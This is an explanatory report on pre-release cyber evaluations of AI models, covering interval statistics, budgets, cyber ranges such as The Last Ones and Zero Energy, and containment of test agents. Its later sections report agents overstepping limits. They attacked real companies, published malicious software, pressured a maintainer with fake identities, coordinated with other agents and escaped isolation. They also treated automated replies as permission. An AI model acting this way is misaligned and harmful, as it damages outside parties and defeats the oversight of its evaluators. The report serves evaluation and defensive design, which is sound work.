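This gives an upper limit of 45%. The lower limit is the success rate at which the chance of at least one success is also 2.5%. Solving 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025 gives 0.3%. For zero successes on 41 vulnerabilities, solving (1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.025 gives an upper limit of about 9%.

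| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 completes the range, 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| A leading US model, 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| Another leading US model, 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Kimi K3 runs its own code, 0 of 41 | 0% | 0% to 9% |

Ten attempts per model are enough to show a large difference but not a small one. Kimi K3 completed the range once, while two other models completed it six and seven times. If Kimi K3 and the model with seven successes had the same success rate, their eight successes would be split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time, so Kimi K3 is very probably worse. For the model with six, the figure is about 6%, which is less conclusive. These results don't show whether the model with seven is better than the model with six.

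The number of completions can make a strong model look like a weak one. In AISI's first test of GPT-5.5, the model completed the same range in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That is only one more completion than Kimi K3 had, although the two models are far apart on other tests. The average step reached is more informative because it reflects progress in all ten attempts, including those that failed.

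A small number of attempts is most misleading when none of them succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). If Kimi K3's rate is 10%, the institutes had about a one in three chance of reporting that it could not complete the range. At that rate, they would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The 9% limit for code execution applies only to vulnerabilities like the 41 in the benchmark, which are all in the same browser engine, and to the set-up that CAISI used. Kimi K3 might still be able to run its own code on up to 9% of such vulnerabilities, or on a far larger share of those in simpler software.

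### Ten attempts on one network

Repeated attempts on the same network show how much an agent's results there depend on luck, but not how the agent would do on a different network, because the machines, the flaws and the route between the machines stay the same each time.

A model might always be able to break into three networks out of ten and never into the other seven. If evaluators build one of the three and run ten attempts, the model succeeds every time, and the 95% interval for its success rate is 69% to 100%. If they build one of the seven, it fails every time, and the interval is 0% to 31%. Both calculations are correct, but an official who applied the first interval to networks in general would greatly overestimate the model's ability. One attempt on each of the ten networks would show that it can break into only three.

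Cyber ranges are too expensive for evaluators to have many of them. DSIT paid almost £1 million for one. At AISI's prices, the same money would cover well over ten thousand attempts. AISI uses several ranges, and its results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were broadly consistent across them. It still treats the ranges as weaker evidence than its 70 shorter tasks, because there are so few ranges.

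Kimi K3's one success supports only the conclusion that the model can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network by itself once it has a way in. Its 10% success rate does not mean that it would take over one in ten companies. The Last Ones has no defenders, so the rate against a protected company could be much lower.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Running the model costs little compared with building the tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts on short cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

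Suppose a contractor has $10,000 for model use and must compare a new model with an older one. At AISI's prices, the contractor could afford the following plan.

| Use | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | 71 tasks × 5 attempts × 2 models × $10 | $7,100 |
| One range | 10 attempts × 2 models × $85 | $1,700 |
| Repairs and repeated attempts | remainder | $1,200 |

The plan depends heavily on the price per attempt. If every attempt at a short task cost AISI's maximum of $60, the first line alone would cost $42,600. The contractor should run a few attempts on hard tasks first and use their actual cost to set the rest of the plan.

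If the budget is too small for that, the contractor can reduce the number of tasks, the attempts per task or the tokens per attempt. Cutting tokens per attempt is usually the worst choice for cyber tests. A billion tokens is enough for ten attempts on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens each, or a hundred attempts with 10 million each. The hundred shorter attempts would almost certainly all fail, because no model has completed the range with so few tokens. A long attempt also gives the results for every smaller token limit without further runs, since evaluators can look up how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded.

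Cutting attempts does much more harm on a single range than on a large set of tasks. Evaluators can still estimate the average well with two attempts at each of 71 tasks, because luck on one task tends to cancel out luck on another. On a single range, the official may want to know whether the model ever succeeds. The 29 attempts needed to detect a success rate of 10% would cost about $2,500 at $85 each. A contractor could pay for these attempts on the new model by making four attempts at each short task instead of five and using a little of the reserve.

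AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that makes some of these cuts automatically. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and it requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. *Knowing When to Stop* reports tests with 200 questions and ten attempts at each, in which optstop needed between 60 and 860 attempts instead of 2,000, a reduction of 57% to 97%, and reached the same overall conclusions. AISI tested it on public benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond, not on long cyberattacks. An evaluation with only five attempts per task has fewer to cut, but cutting even a few is worthwhile when each costs $85.

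#### The attacker's budget

The right token budget also depends on which attacker the evaluation is concerned with. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. This cost is high when the budget is so small that nearly every attempt fails. It falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises again when the extra tokens go to agents that are hopelessly stuck. The budget at which it is lowest is roughly what a criminal looking for value would spend per attempt. A government agency can spend far more, so an evaluation concerned with state attackers should use a budget well above that level.

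The cost per success is very uncertain when a model succeeds only a few times. If each attempt costs $85 and the model succeeds once in ten attempts, the estimated cost per success is $850, but the confidence interval runs from about $190 to $34,000. A gang might regard $190 as trivial, but at $34,000 it might prefer to hire a person.

Giving every model ten attempts also favours expensive models, because an attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with a cheaper one. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have no chance, since it didn't get as far in the range as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated attempts don't help if the agent always gets stuck at the same step. Still, a report on a cheap model should include what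 an attacker could achieve with a fixed budget as well as with a fixed number of attempts.

#### Fitting the attempts into three days

Irregular usually delivers its results within 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In that time, it runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and an older one for comparison. At up to $20 each, 2,000 simulations would cost as much as $40,000. Irregular can work this fast because it has already built the tests and works regularly with the developers, so a contractor starting from nothing could not realistically match its speed.

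For the contractor with $10,000, time could be a bigger problem than money. Its plan includes 710 attempts at short tasks. If each attempt used 50 million tokens, and each call again took a minute and processed 100,000 tokens, an attempt would last more than eight hours. Finishing them all within 48 hours would mean running about 120 at once and processing 12 million tokens a minute across the two models. Many attempts will end early because the agent succeeds, so the actual requirement will be lower, but the contractor should agree on a rate with the providers before promising a date.

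If the providers offer too little, the contractor can run the older model before the new one arrives, as long as it uses the same scaffold, tasks and token budget for both. This halves the work left for the three days. The contractor should also start the range attempts first, because each could take 17 hours and a crash near the end would leave little time to repeat it.

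## Building realistic networks to test attack ability

By the spring of 2026, AISI's short cyber tasks could barely distinguish between the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. These tasks test skills such as reverse engineering in self-contained set-ups. An intruder in a company's network also has to work out which machines matter, collect credentials, move from one machine to the next, and use information found ten hours earlier.

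Evaluators test this longer sequence on a cyber range. The agent has to choose its own targets there, and many of the machines may be useless to it, whereas in a CTF it usually knows which machine to attack and that the machine has a flaw. Evaluators can also let the agent break things on a range and then restore every machine. A live network that people rely on would be the most realistic target, but an agent that crashed a hospital's server could harm patients, and evaluators couldn't return the hospital's network to its earlier state to give a second model the same test.

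### From a threat to a working range

Designing a range starts with choosing the threat. For its range, the hospital ministry has already chosen a gang that has one ordinary user's password and wants control of the account server. The agent therefore starts with that password and succeeds if it takes control of the server.

The contractor then sets up the machines. These are usually virtual machines, software imitations of computers, and one physical server can run dozens of them. The contractor divides them into subnets, sections of a network with controlled traffic between them. Office computers could go in one subnet, patient records in another, and the account server in a third. The machines also need user accounts, files and installed programs, or the agent will have nothing to search through.

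Next, the contractor plants weaknesses that together form the attack path. A weakness that few real hospitals have makes the test less relevant, and one that any agent spots immediately adds a step without adding difficulty. Along this path, the agent might explore the office subnet, gain a second account with more rights, use it to enter another subnet, and obtain administrator rights there. A chain like this is easy to score, but if an agent can't get through one stage, evaluators learn nothing about its ability at the later ones.

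DSIT's contract with Hack The Box for an infrastructure range required the range to work with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, but did not require the company to build an agent. AISI can therefore use the same agent scaffold on every range, so differences in scores are less likely to come from the agent's tools.

The contract also required a solver for each task, to show that it can be solved. If the solver is a script that carries out the attack, the contractor can run it after every change to check that nothing has broken. But the script follows only the intended route, so it won't reveal an accidental shortcut.

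DSIT wanted an automatic grader that gives details of the agent's success. For the hospital range, the contractor could place a different random string behind each stage and have the grader check which ones the agent submits. A grader that searched for particular commands would be worse, because it would give no credit to an agent that found another way to the account server.

The supplier also had to provide human baselines and estimate how much expertise each task requires. Baselines for long attacks are expensive. If five specialists each need 20 hours, the baseline takes 100 hours of skilled work. The people who built the range can't take part because they know the solution.

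Under the contract, the supplier was not allowed to test the task details on any model with logging. A builder who asks a commercial chatbot whether a puzzle is too easy could leak it to the developer before AISI has used the range. The supplier could still use a model on its own computers with logging switched off. But the most capable models generally run only on their developers' servers, so the supplier may have to guess how difficult the range is for them. DSIT put the same condition in its contract for the office-network range.

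Evaluators have to return every machine to its starting state between attempts. Otherwise, a password changed or a tool left behind in one attempt could affect the next. Evaluators can reset virtual machines by reloading saved copies, and they can give each attempt its own copy of the whole network. They can then run the solver on one fresh copy to confirm that the reset worked.

The agent's instructions must also specify which machines belong to the range. According to OpenAI, AISI tested agents in July 2026 on three connected environments with one final flag, and the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope.

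### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated company network of about 20 machines. The agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to McFadyen and colleagues. It has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines, reverse-engineer software and establish further access. Evaluators track progress using nine milestones, which group the range's 32 steps.

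In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* page, AISI credits the American security company with designing and building its ranges. SpecterOps is probably the supplier listed as "SpecOpsInc" in DSIT's notice for the office-network range. It also sells dozens of ready-made scenarios and can host many copies at once, which would suit a government that needs a range within days. The company says its customers include AI developers as well as governments, so a buyer should ask whether a developer has already run its models on the same scenario.

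AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that operates physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as having seven steps. Part of the range consists of ordinary IT systems.

In ten attempts on The Last Ones, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A complete attempt is 32 steps, so Mythos Preview's seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the improvement therefore came from the three complete attempts.

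A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in three, one more than in AISI's first test of that model. By July, even an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had finished once.

The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If they had the same success rate, their nine completions would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version also did better on the Cooling Tower range, completing it in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one never did. AISI warned against concluding that the earlier version was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT systems. A separate starting point beyond those systems would have tested the industrial part directly.

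### Why steps are not equal units of work

The Last Ones has more than four times as many steps as Cooling Tower, but a model completed it before any completed Cooling Tower. The builder decides where each step begins and ends, so a step can take a few minutes of exploration or many hours of research.

Suppose the first 16 steps of a range take an expert 15 minutes each and the last 16 take an hour each, so the whole attack takes 20 hours. An agent that stops after step 16 has completed half the steps but only four hours of expert work, a fifth of the total. If its successor completes step 22, it adds six hours of expert work, more than the older agent completed altogether. A commissioning body should therefore ask the builder to estimate the time for each step.

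Those times are uncertain too. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is AISI's estimate of how long an expert would need. Even for its shorter tasks, AISI timed human experts on only slightly more than a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had few human baselines for the longest tasks, and it notes that different experts might be faster or slower. If later trials showed that experts needed 14 or 30 hours for The Last Ones, a claim that a model had done 20 hours of expert work would be wrong.

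The step count also doesn't show why an agent stopped. The agent may lack the skill for the next step, or it may be unable to plan and keep track of its work for so long, as AISI points out. Evaluators could test this by starting a fresh agent just before the difficult step, with the credentials and notes it would have collected by then. If the fresh agent completes the step, the length of the attack was probably the obstacle.

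### Zero Energy and its missing solution

In April, AISI expected that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the best models, and it began building harder ones. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

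The simulated company does sensitive commercial research and has separate systems of Windows accounts for corporate staff, network management and research. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines (endpoint protection). The agents started without an account, and their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. The successful agents planned experiments, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen behaviour like this on its earlier ranges.

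| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts completed | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11, plus one lost to an infrastructure fault | none |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 74% to 100% | 72% to 100% | not calculated |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | |

The success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, but the newer one cost about 60% less per success. Costs can therefore still show progress once every attempt succeeds. Some headlines, including Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, used the time of the fastest attempt, which was 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median was almost three times as long.

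A wrongly configured router makes the results harder to interpret. It let the agents reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The agents had no login credentials, but AISI considers that they began from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The results are therefore strong evidence of what the models can do from inside this network, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to isolate the network better and test the two starting positions separately.

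Failures are also harder to interpret when the builder has not planted a route, because the network may have no way through. When the weaknesses are planted, a solver shows that an agent could have succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became much more informative once the Astra models had shown that the range was solvable.

AISI also misjudged the difficulty. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, Engadget reported. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An evaluator who buys one very hard range at a time may see it go from unsolved to always solved between two releases, as Zero Energy did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Ranges at several levels of difficulty would be more likely to identify models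 of intermediate ability. Evaluators could also build one network whose defences they can switch on individually.

### The parts of realism

A more realistic network is not always harder to attack. Some missing features would get in an intruder's way, while others would help.

The Last Ones and Zero Energy are both small. In a company with thousands of machines, an agent has far more to search and remember, but it may need only one badly managed machine to get started. Zero Energy also runs entirely on the simulated company's own computers, while most organisations use cloud services to manage user accounts, so its results provide little evidence about attacks on those services.

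Neither range has active defenders, meaning people or AI systems that investigate an intrusion and respond to it. The Last Ones also has no defensive software. A security team could disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password or change the network while the agent is still planning its next move.

**Alerts with consequences.** On The Last Ones, an agent loses nothing by doing things that would set off an alarm in a real company, so it can keep trying noisy approaches until one works. Zero Energy has automated endpoint protection, but nobody follows up its warnings, so an agent that triggers one can try something else. An intruder facing a competent security team might not get another chance.

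Real employees create noise on a network by logging in, copying files and forgetting passwords. This activity can hide an intruder and leaves more accounts and documents to find, but it also makes the network harder for the agent to understand. Zero Energy has no real users and none of the old systems and forgotten files that accumulate in a working company.

**Unplanned weaknesses.** The builders of The Last Ones planted its weaknesses for attackers to find. In a real company, weaknesses come from mistakes and neglect, so an attacker can't assume that a route exists. Zero Energy is much more realistic in this respect, and the router error was an accidental weakness like those in real networks. The NCSC thinks the range may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

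**Internet access.** AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. This kept agents from reaching outside systems, but they also couldn't look up documentation or download tools, which a criminal's agent could do. Internet access is the only feature on this list whose absence almost certainly made the test harder.

Zero Energy had further gaps that favoured the agents. The range did not include security updates from September 2026 onwards, so flaws that a careful company would have fixed may still have been open. AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates login credentials, because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This could have made some stages easier. Simulating the network caused this problem, since a company with ordinary computers could have left the protections on.

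Completing The Last Ones, as Kimi K3 did, shows only that a model can take over a small, badly defended network once it has access. Completing Zero Energy shows that a model can do the same to a small network with much better protection and no intended attack route. The NCSC still warned that this result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. It thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

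### Adding defenders

AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. These would fill the largest gap in the current evidence, but they would be difficult to use at short notice. Watching all 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken an analyst about 185 hours, based on the median attempt length. Analysts also differ in skill and learn from earlier attempts, so the twelfth attempt might face a better defence than the first.

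An AI defender could watch every attempt for less money. Evaluators would need to use the same version for every model they test and publish how well it detects known attacks. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether an attack went undetected because the attacker was stealthy or because the defender was poor.

As a cheaper compromise, evaluators could choose certain alerts in advance and either end an attempt automatically when one occurs, or let it continue and report how many successful attempts triggered none. The second option still shows what the agent could do on an undefended network. Irregular is considering a similar addition to its tests, requiring an agent to reach its goal without setting off specified alerts or logs.

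Stealth may well improve more slowly than other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on short evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. On vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. The large difference between these models on Zero Energy, where nobody responds to alerts, is therefore weak evidence of an equally large difference against a security team that responds.

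The same assessment shows that a model's results depend heavily on which simulated network is used. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's network attack simulation challenges but never completed Zero Energy.

### Real products as targets

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark is less artificial than a cyber range because its targets are real products, many with the defences they have in ordinary use. Irregular hosts the targets itself, so the agents don't attack systems that other people depend on.

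A program can check whether the agent fully succeeded, because a hidden value becomes visible only when the agent reaches its goal. But with no planted flaws, Irregular doesn't know in advance which attack route will work.

Irregular therefore has to predict each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language, how thoroughly other people have searched the software for flaws, the strength of the defences, and the likely length of the attack. It sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite, and revises its estimates after seeing what the models do. Since any one prediction can be wrong, as AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests, Irregular judges a model on the whole set.

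Partial success is also harder to grade here than on a chain of planned steps. Irregular puts markers in places that an agent shouldn't be able to see. On one phone, for example, it installs an app with a unique name. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed, so if the name appears in the reasoning of an agent that has only browser access, the agent has probably found a flaw. This method works only if evaluators can read the model's reasoning. Experts then review unusual results, with help from a grading model that Irregular has calibrated against human decisions. A novel attack could take them much longer to assess than a list of submitted flags.

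FrontierCyber can produce evidence that a range with planted flaws cannot. In early tests, models found previously unknown vulnerabilities, and one combined several flaws to reach private information on a phone. Finding a new flaw in widely used software is evidence of danger outside the laboratory because many other organisations may have the same flaw. Some challenges instead use an older version of a product with a publicly known flaw. Irregular labels these separately because they test whether a model can exploit a flaw rather than discover one.

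Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, although it lacked recent updates and some Windows protections. The two organisations tested different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. An official comparing the reports should check which defences each one lists rather than rely on the word "hardened".

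An organisation can also test a copy of its own systems. UK AISI tried this with its cloud platform, and one model found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could understand the chain but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Such a test is very useful to the organisation because it can repair the weakness immediately, but the repair means that the next model faces a different test.

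The table compares these approaches. The entries for ranges with active defenders are expectations, because AISI has not yet published results from one.

| Target | What it adds in realism | Repeatability | Grading | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range with a planted path, such as The Last Ones | Many stages across connected machines | High, since every attempt can use an identical copy | Automatic, with credit for each step | Months to build the network, weaknesses and solver |
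| Hardened range without a planted path, such as Zero Energy | Working defences and no guaranteed route | High if the software versions stay fixed | Automatic for the final goal, harder for partial progress | Five months for Zero Energy |
| Range with active defenders | An opponent who notices and responds | Lower, since defenders vary and learn | Has to cover detection as well as success | A range, plus trained people or a tested AI defender |
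| FrontierCyber | Real products and unknown flaws | Good only for models tested at the same time | Automatic for the final goal, with expert review of partial progress | About six months of work before Irregular published its method, and continuing updates |
| Copy of an organisation's own platform | The configuration that the organisation really uses | Changes when staff repair what the model found | Staff have to confirm the weakness | Little, if a separate copy already exists |

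### Running a long range at short notice

Even on a finished range, attempts can take too long for a short evaluation. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy is 42 hours, so 12 attempts run one after another would take about three weeks. Running all 12 at once would require 12 working copies of the network, and half the attempts would still be unfinished after 42 hours. Model use for the 12 attempts would cost roughly $5,000 if the median cost is typical.

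When evaluators have only three days, they should run a planted range alongside the hardened one. If the model doesn't complete the hardened range before the deadline, the planted range will at least show how many stages it can manage. Evaluators should report unfinished attempts separately, not as failures. At 42 hours, about half of GPT-6 Astra's attempts would have looked like failures, although every attempt that ran to its end succeeded.

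## Keeping test agents within authorised limits

An agent that can take over a simulated company may also be able to take over a real one, so evaluators have to keep it away from systems they don't own. The authorised limits of a test start with the evaluators' intentions about which systems the agent may touch and what it may do to them. Evaluators should state these limits in the agent's instructions and set up the network so that anything else is physically impossible. But the network can allow more than they realise, and they can leave out a rule that seemed too obvious to write down.

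In 2026, OpenAI meant to isolate an internal cyber evaluation, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the isolation and reached Hugging Face, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts. Irregular also meant to isolate its tests that year but left them connected to the internet by mistake. AISI connected its test on purpose but didn't explain what the agents could use the connection for.

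| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the network allowed | Internet access, by mistake | Internet access, on purpose |
| What the instructions said | The agent has no internet access | Attack these networks and leave these systems alone, with no rules for using the internet |
| What the evaluators meant | Attack only the simulated company | Download tools from the internet, but attack only the simulated networks |

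### A fictional company with a real company's name

One of Irregular's tests measured whether a model could help a malicious employee get into the production database of a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company, but in their initial review they missed a little-known website whose domain matched the name. The agent's instructions included this name and the simulated target's internal addresses.

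Nearly all the agents stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of runs, agents found the real website, broke in and got access to a production database. Irregular says the site lacked several common security measures, so the break-ins are weak evidence of how capable the models are.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in these tests, and The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) names Meta as a third affected developer. Anthropic (2026) counts four incidents in seven runs, all in tests from the same contractor, which The Blaze identifies as Irregular. The earliest happened in January 2026, about six months before the companies discovered the problem. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Two of the organisations Anthropic contacted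 had not noticed anything until then, according to SC Media.

Irregular attributes the incidents its customers disclosed to one underlying issue in a single test scenario and says they are not materially separate. This claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which agents attacked several unrelated organisations in different ways. Irregular also did not say how many real systems were attacked. The Blaze reported that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of using ambiguous language to make several break-ins sound like one. One mistake may well explain all the break-ins, but a commissioning body also needs to know how many outsiders were harmed.

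The open connection was the main fault, but Anthropic also reports that none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it had found was real, then assumed that it could attack because the company was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic reran parts of the attempt with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. One sentence about scope might have prevented some of the damage.

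Partial evidence that its surroundings were real probably would not have been enough to stop Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited the model's record to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### Open access without rules for using it

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that with earlier models, it had not been clear that agents needed to be told explicitly not to misuse the internet or deceive people.

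Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

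The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that an agent running on another developer's model had left exposed. Evaluators can reset a simulated network between attempts, but not the internet. The 21% and 3% are therefore poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave by itself.

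AISI found out on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation as it ran.

A faulty prompt may have made things worse. In some runs, it led the agent to believe it could not solve the range without exceeding the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the incident, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. An evaluator can easily make this kind of mistake in a prompt when adapting a range in a hurry. Running the solver before the first attempt will not reveal the mistake if only the prompt is wrong, so someone also has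 to read the final prompt and check that it leaves the agent a permitted way to succeed.

### Does the agent need the internet?

Evaluators allow test agents internet access because real attackers have it, and an agent without it may fail at a task a criminal's agent could complete. Irregular argues that cutting off access makes threat scenarios less realistic and undermines the purpose of testing a model before release.

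A test agent with internet access could attack people who have not agreed to take part in the test. They bear this risk for the evaluator's benefit, and the measurement may not improve, since the agent might find a published solution or something left behind by an earlier agent.

Evaluators can start a short evaluation offline, because an agent that succeeds without the internet has already shown it has the capability. GPT-6 Astra completed the Zero Energy range with the internet off, so access could not have changed the conclusion that it can take over that network. Only an offline failure leaves doubt about what the agent could have done with more resources. Evaluators can consider limited internet access for such failures, but only if they would affect the official's decision.

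Of the several designs between full isolation and open access, the most cautious puts tools, documentation and copies of online services inside the test network. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* (2026) proposes starting this way, then moving to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Evaluators would allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval.

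American government guidance from October 2026 recommends a strict allowlist, which blocks every destination the evaluators have not approved. Any necessary traffic passes through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These controls would have stopped agents in Irregular's test from reaching the company with the matching name, provided the gateway worked.

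An allowlist of whole websites is still too loose for some tests. GitHub, the code-sharing platform where an agent in AISI's test proposed its malicious code, is also an obvious place to download security tools. Evaluators who approve GitHub need to allow downloads but block posts, new accounts and proposed changes to other people's code. They can avoid most of this problem by downloading the tools themselves beforehand.

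The gateway can also have flaws. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, agents escaped through an unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages, which was meant to give them safe, limited access. Evaluators therefore need a second barrier behind the gateway and an alarm that goes off when an agent gets past the gateway.

### Measuring out-of-scope attacks in a simulation

After its incident, AISI built a test of whether models would attack outside their authorised limits. The agents could reach what looked like internet targets, but everything was simulated. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. It counted how often each model completed a supply chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, against a target outside the scope of the task. The results appear in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not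 to* (2026):

| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI then tightened the prompt to restrict the agents to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. This is the best evidence that evaluators can't rely on clear instructions alone, because AISI directly tested a stricter prompt.

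Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Evaluators often use automated replies to keep an unattended agent working overnight. A safer reply would repeat the authorised limits and refuse permission for anything beyond them.

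The percentages count only completed attacks on outsiders, so they depend on skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.5's zero could partly reflect weaker ability. AISI's main concern is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A model that believes nobody can get hurt may attack more readily than it would on the real internet. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

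Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for presenting Astra at launch as much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning the independent findings that undercut that claim. OpenAI did describe such findings in the longer system card. A government deciding how tightly to contain a model therefore shouldn't depend on the developer's summary.

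Anthropic has also built simulations, including a faulty capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates can't be compared with AISI's because the tasks differ, but both sets of results show that test agents need to be contained.

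In a short evaluation, a test like this would be most useful before the main cyber tests begin. Evaluators could run it on the first day, in a fully isolated network, and use the result to decide how closely to supervise the agents. They should keep the network isolated even if the result is good, because a rare behaviour can easily fail to appear in a few dozen simulated runs and may depend on circumstances that the simulation doesn't include.

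### Checks and alarms in a three-day evaluation

Evaluators with only two or three days to deliver results may reuse a scenario that worked last time without checking it again. But people register new domains all the time, so a fictional name that matched nothing in March may belong to a real company in July. Irregular now recommends rechecking names and domains before each run. Evaluators can do most of this automatically by looking up every invented name and address in the scenario.

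Evaluators can also test the isolation by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine. This takes minutes and might have exposed the fault in Irregular's tests long before July. Evaluators should repeat the check after every change to the network, since a single wrong setting can restore the connection.

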